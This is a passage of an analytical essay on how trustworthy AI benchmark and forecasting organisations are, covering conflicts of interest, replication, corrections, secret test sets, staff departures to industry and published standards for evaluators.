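Early access to the questions is stronger evidence of bias than funding because someone can test whether access helped, while a list of donors doesn't show whether funding affected the results. Epoch's holdout comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro could have shown that access helped OpenAI, though the result was inconclusive.

It is better still if outsiders can recompute the result, because then they don't need to trust the publisher's arithmetic and can test how changing an assumption affects the result. titotal found the speed-up error in AI 2027 this way, and ErnestScribbler and Fithian reanalysed METR's results. But everyone who runs the same numbers through the same code will repeat any mistake in the answer key.

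Outsiders can test Arena's ranking method but can't recompute its current ranking, because Arena has published its code but only a fraction of its data. In January 2026 the company reported 50 million new votes since the previous spring and 145,000 open battles, about 0.3% as many. Its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is therefore only partly right to claim that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data".

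It is much harder to tell whether a publisher has reported every run, unless there is a log of attempts or a rule that requires publication. Arena has such a rule for models that are already public. Once it starts testing one, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model.

The same policy addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a company that wants an early place on the leaderboard to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The Arena removes the entry if they differ. This promise is useful because others can compare the two models once the public version is out.

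METR labels its evaluations to show whether the AI company took part, and accepts no payment for risk assessments. Readers can use the labels to check whether reports with company involvement are consistently more favourable. But METR holds back time horizons it isn't confident in, so its chart doesn't show everything it has measured.

A correction can count for or against a publisher. An organisation that has never corrected anything may have made no mistakes, or may not have looked for any. Corrections are most reassuring when they weaken the publisher's earlier claims, explain what went wrong and leave the old figures available. The AI Futures Project's dated corrections and Epoch's revision of FrontierMath meet that standard, though critics also helped both organisations.

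For a forecaster, the best evidence is a long list of dated predictions that somebody else has scored.

The table applies these tests to the six organisations:

| | Interest or early access | What outsiders can recompute | Are all results public? | Notable correction or warning | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Sells evaluations to companies it ranks | The method, on a sample of votes | No, companies can withdraw unreleased models | Tightened its rules after Llama 4 | *The Leaderboard Illusion* |
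| Epoch AI | Works for AI companies, and OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath | Little on FrontierMath | Not all work for clients | Corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath | A reader found an error in a public sample |
| METR | Free model use from AI companies | The fitted curve, but not the runs | No, it holds back uncertain horizons | Cut recent horizons by up to 20% | Several reanalyses |
| ARC Prize | Five AI laboratories sponsor ARC-AGI-3 | Scores on the public games | All twelve for GPT-6 Astra | Reported that the released o3 was weaker than the one it had tested | An academic panel, announced in 2025 |
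| AI Futures Project | Grades its own scenario | The model, from its code | Medians from successive versions | Fixed a bug worth nine months | titotal and other critics |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Runs the benchmark behind its claim of parity | Scores for hundreds of entries | Forecasts from those entries | Warned that its experts underestimate progress | Dominus and Good Judgment |

No organisation does best in every column, so an overall grade would hide important differences. METR has the fewest financial ties to AI companies but publishes horizons selectively. The AI Futures Project is the most open about its calculations, but most of its inputs are guesses. The Arena's private variants matter most to someone choosing a chatbot, while the shortage of long tasks matters more to someone extending METR's trend to 2030.

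### Whether to discount a claim because of its source

Some readers trust a claim less when its source has something to gain, as participants in *The Trust Paradox* mostly did. One participant trusted colleagues most, then independent companies, and the model's developer least. Other readers think people should check the claim and ignore who made it.

An example with invented numbers shows where each approach works. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is better than its rival. An evaluator with no stake reports "better" 90% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it isn't. An evaluator with a stake does so 95% and 40% of the time. An outsider who is as reliable as the neutral evaluator then repeats the test independently and gets the same answer:

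| Chance that the new model is better | Evaluator with no stake | Evaluator with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 50% | 50% |
| After the evaluator reports "better" | 90% | 70% |
| After the outsider agrees | 99% | 96% |

The source of a score matters a lot before anyone has checked the score and very little afterwards. It is reasonable to discount a score on launch day because of who published it, but a reader who still does so after two independent replications is mostly ignoring evidence.

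In the same example, if the evaluator with a stake reports that the new model is not better, the report has a 92% chance of being right, compared with 90% for the same report from the neutral evaluator. A claim against the publisher's own interest therefore deserves slightly more trust than usual, which is one reason to take OpenAI seriously when it audits a coding test it had recommended.

Real motives are hard to quantify. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. Critics think that date was far too late, largely because the model underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Some suspect that social pressure determined the answer in advance, though they don't accuse Cotra of deliberate deception. They argue that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something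 else until the date looked respectable again.

Defenders reply that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so Cotra had little freedom to choose a convenient figure. Critics answer that her later update made about five different changes that brought the date forward, so the original model must have had room for an earlier date. They are also suspicious that the update followed the general mood, although Cotra attributed it mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

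Neither side can know Cotra's motives, and a theory of hidden social pressure can explain almost any result. The useful part of the exchange was about how many inputs she could have changed and by how much, which anyone can investigate. Suspicion is a reasonable guide to which assumptions to examine first, but a poor substitute for examining them, because the same suspicion would apply to a forecaster who had moved in the opposite direction to please a different audience.

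### Secret questions and outside checking

Keeping test questions secret is the usual defence against contamination, but there is also a case for doing so when no question has leaked. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer, who each know about only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model to get the best score, and the evaluator then runs the test.

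If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer has no reason to improve anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed set of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society if it omits some important ones. This holds even if the developer never sees the exact questions, because a developer who knows that the test covers only algebra and Python can still neglect Swahili.

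Now suppose that the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer doesn't know what the collection contains, so its best strategy is to do well on everything that might be in it, including important tasks that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how much society can then lose:

$$\max_{\theta}u(\theta)-u(\theta_M)\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

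Here $u(\theta)$ is the average performance of model $\theta$ on all the tasks that matter, weighted by their importance $\mu$, and $\theta_M$ is the model the developer builds. $B$ is the largest possible gap in score between two models on a single task. $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about which tasks may come up, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far that belief is from $\mu$. TV runs from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

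If coding and translation matter equally but the developer expects coding 60% of the time, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 40% of $B$, which is a loose limit. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the formula gives no guarantee once the distance reaches 0.25. The theorem supports secrecy only where developers have a fairly accurate idea of what matters.

Testing on one task also makes for a very noisy score. Using more tasks reduces the noise but lets the developer learn faster what the collection contains. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks and a model's scores on them have a standard deviation of 40 points. If the developer starts with an accurate idea of what matters and then learns from each round, the formulas in the paper give roughly these results:

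| Tasks in each round | Standard error of the score | Limit on the loss after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 10% of $B$ |
| 4 | 20 points | 36% of $B$ |
| 16 | 10 points | No guarantee |

The remedy is to keep adding tasks that fill gaps in the collection, so that what the developer learned last year becomes less useful. Truong and colleagues simulated this with a model of eight skills, fitted to the answers of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. The simulated evaluator initially knew about only four of the skills. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and added new ones slowly, which they believe describes many benchmarks today. The simulation represented developers as mathematical formulas, so it doesn't show how companies would behave.

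Updating benchmarks quickly also takes a lot of resources. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known Stanford leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They concede that private benchmarks can make evaluators harder to audit and less accountable to the public.

They assume that every task measures what it should, so their theory doesn't cover what went wrong with FrontierMath. FrontierMath's problems were secret, so mathematicians couldn't see the faulty ones, whereas anyone could look for the unfair tests in SWE-bench.

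Outsiders can check a test without the whole test being published. Because 42% of the FrontierMath problems were faulty, an outsider who checked ten at random would have had a 99.6% chance of drawing at least one faulty problem. A reviewer who recognised only half of the faults would still have had a 91% chance of finding one. A few mathematicians who had signed confidentiality agreements could therefore have reported the faults in November 2024.

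ARC Prize is trying something similar, with an independent academic panel that is supposed to audit how it verifies scores. That should deter favouritism, although auditing the process does not establish whether each game is fair. For a test with real consequences, the best compromise is probably to keep the current questions secret, let outsiders examine a random sample, and publish questions once they are retired. Developers would learn something from the retired questions, but Truong and colleagues' results suggest that this does less harm if the new ones cover different material.

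### When forecasters leave for the industry

In April 2025, three former Epoch AI staff members announced Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. One of them was Tamay Besiroglu, who had responded on Epoch's behalf in the dispute over OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. The announcement started an argument about what people who study AI progress for the public may later do with their knowledge.

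Critics objected that Epoch had received money and goodwill from people who fear that AI is advancing too fast, and that its staff were now using the expertise and contacts they gained through that support to speed AI up. Donors who want to reduce risks have seen such projects end up advancing AI before, so they have reason to ask what a research institute's employees will do next.

The other side replied that the founders may sincerely believe automation is good for the world. One of them had estimated that artificial general intelligence was 30 to 40 years away, and someone with that view has less reason to see a start-up as reckless. If a forecasting body hired only people who expected powerful AI soon and feared it, its forecasts would reflect the opinions it had selected for. Epoch states that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it is neutral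 as an organisation.

Some people proposed, as a compromise, that a forecasting body hire people with a wide range of views but expect all of them to avoid certain conflicts of interest, perhaps by contract. Opponents doubted that a contract forbidding someone to found a company would be legal in many places. They also thought an informal rule would be either too weak to stop anyone or strong enough to put off people who disagreed with it.

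Much of this argument is about loyalty to a cause, which matters more to donors than to readers who only want to know whether a published figure is right. Those readers have a stronger claim to be told about conflicts of interest while the work is going on. A researcher who is negotiating with an AI company, or raising money for a start-up, should disclose that and stop working on any score or forecast that could affect the company's value. They should also not take confidential test questions with them when they leave. These rules don't restrict what researchers believe or where they work later, so they avoid most of the objection about conformity. They wouldn't satisfy critics who think founding Mechanize was wrong in itself.

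The departure is also weak evidence about Epoch's earlier work. Someone who expects to profit from automation might exaggerate how near it is, but at least one founder had publicly argued for longer timelines. The better test is again to check whether the errors in Epoch's published work favour one side.

### Published standards for evaluators

Several groups have tried to turn questions like these into standards. BetterBench, by Reuel and colleagues, is a checklist of 46 practices for people who build benchmarks. It covers every stage of a benchmark, from defining the ability it measures to deciding when to retire it. The practices include providing code that lets others repeat the evaluation and reporting statistical uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues used this checklist to produce their counts of missing replication scripts.

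STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models, starting with tests of chemical and biological dangers. Under it, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they graded the answers, how they got the best performance out of the model, and how well people do on the same test. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, their access to the model and the openness of the process.

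These standards are justified more by what readers need to know than by measured results. The FrontierMath affair gives a rough idea of what they could achieve. If OpenAI had reported the harness, the computing budget and the exact set of problems behind o3's 25%, as STREAM requires in its own field, outsiders wouldn't have had to guess why Epoch got 10%. A rule about independence could have exposed OpenAI's role at the launch. But a publisher can meet every reporting requirement and still have errors in its answer key, because a checklist can confirm that experts reviewed the problems but not that they reviewed them well.

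Someone could test BetterBench fairly easily by scoring a new group of benchmarks in the same way and checking whether more of them publish replication scripts than in Reuel and colleagues' original counts. Showing that the results had also become more accurate would take more work, because researchers would have to recheck the answers in benchmarks with high and low BetterBench scores and compare how many errors they found.

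Gasser and colleagues want periodic independent reviews of whether a metric still tracks what it was designed to measure, several evaluators with different incentives, and a sunset clause that retires a benchmark unless someone revalidates it. Their warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, and benchmark gains without matching gains in real use.

These proposals are also untested for AI benchmarks, but the sunset clause has an advantage over voluntary reporting because it would require a benchmark's makers to show that it still works. At present, a benchmark stays in use until somebody proves that it is broken, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified after 18 months. A yearly deadline would have forced Epoch to recheck FrontierMath in November 2025, seven months before it published the corrections. The benefit would depend on how thorough the review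 was, since a publisher could renew its own test after a cursory look at its existing documentation.
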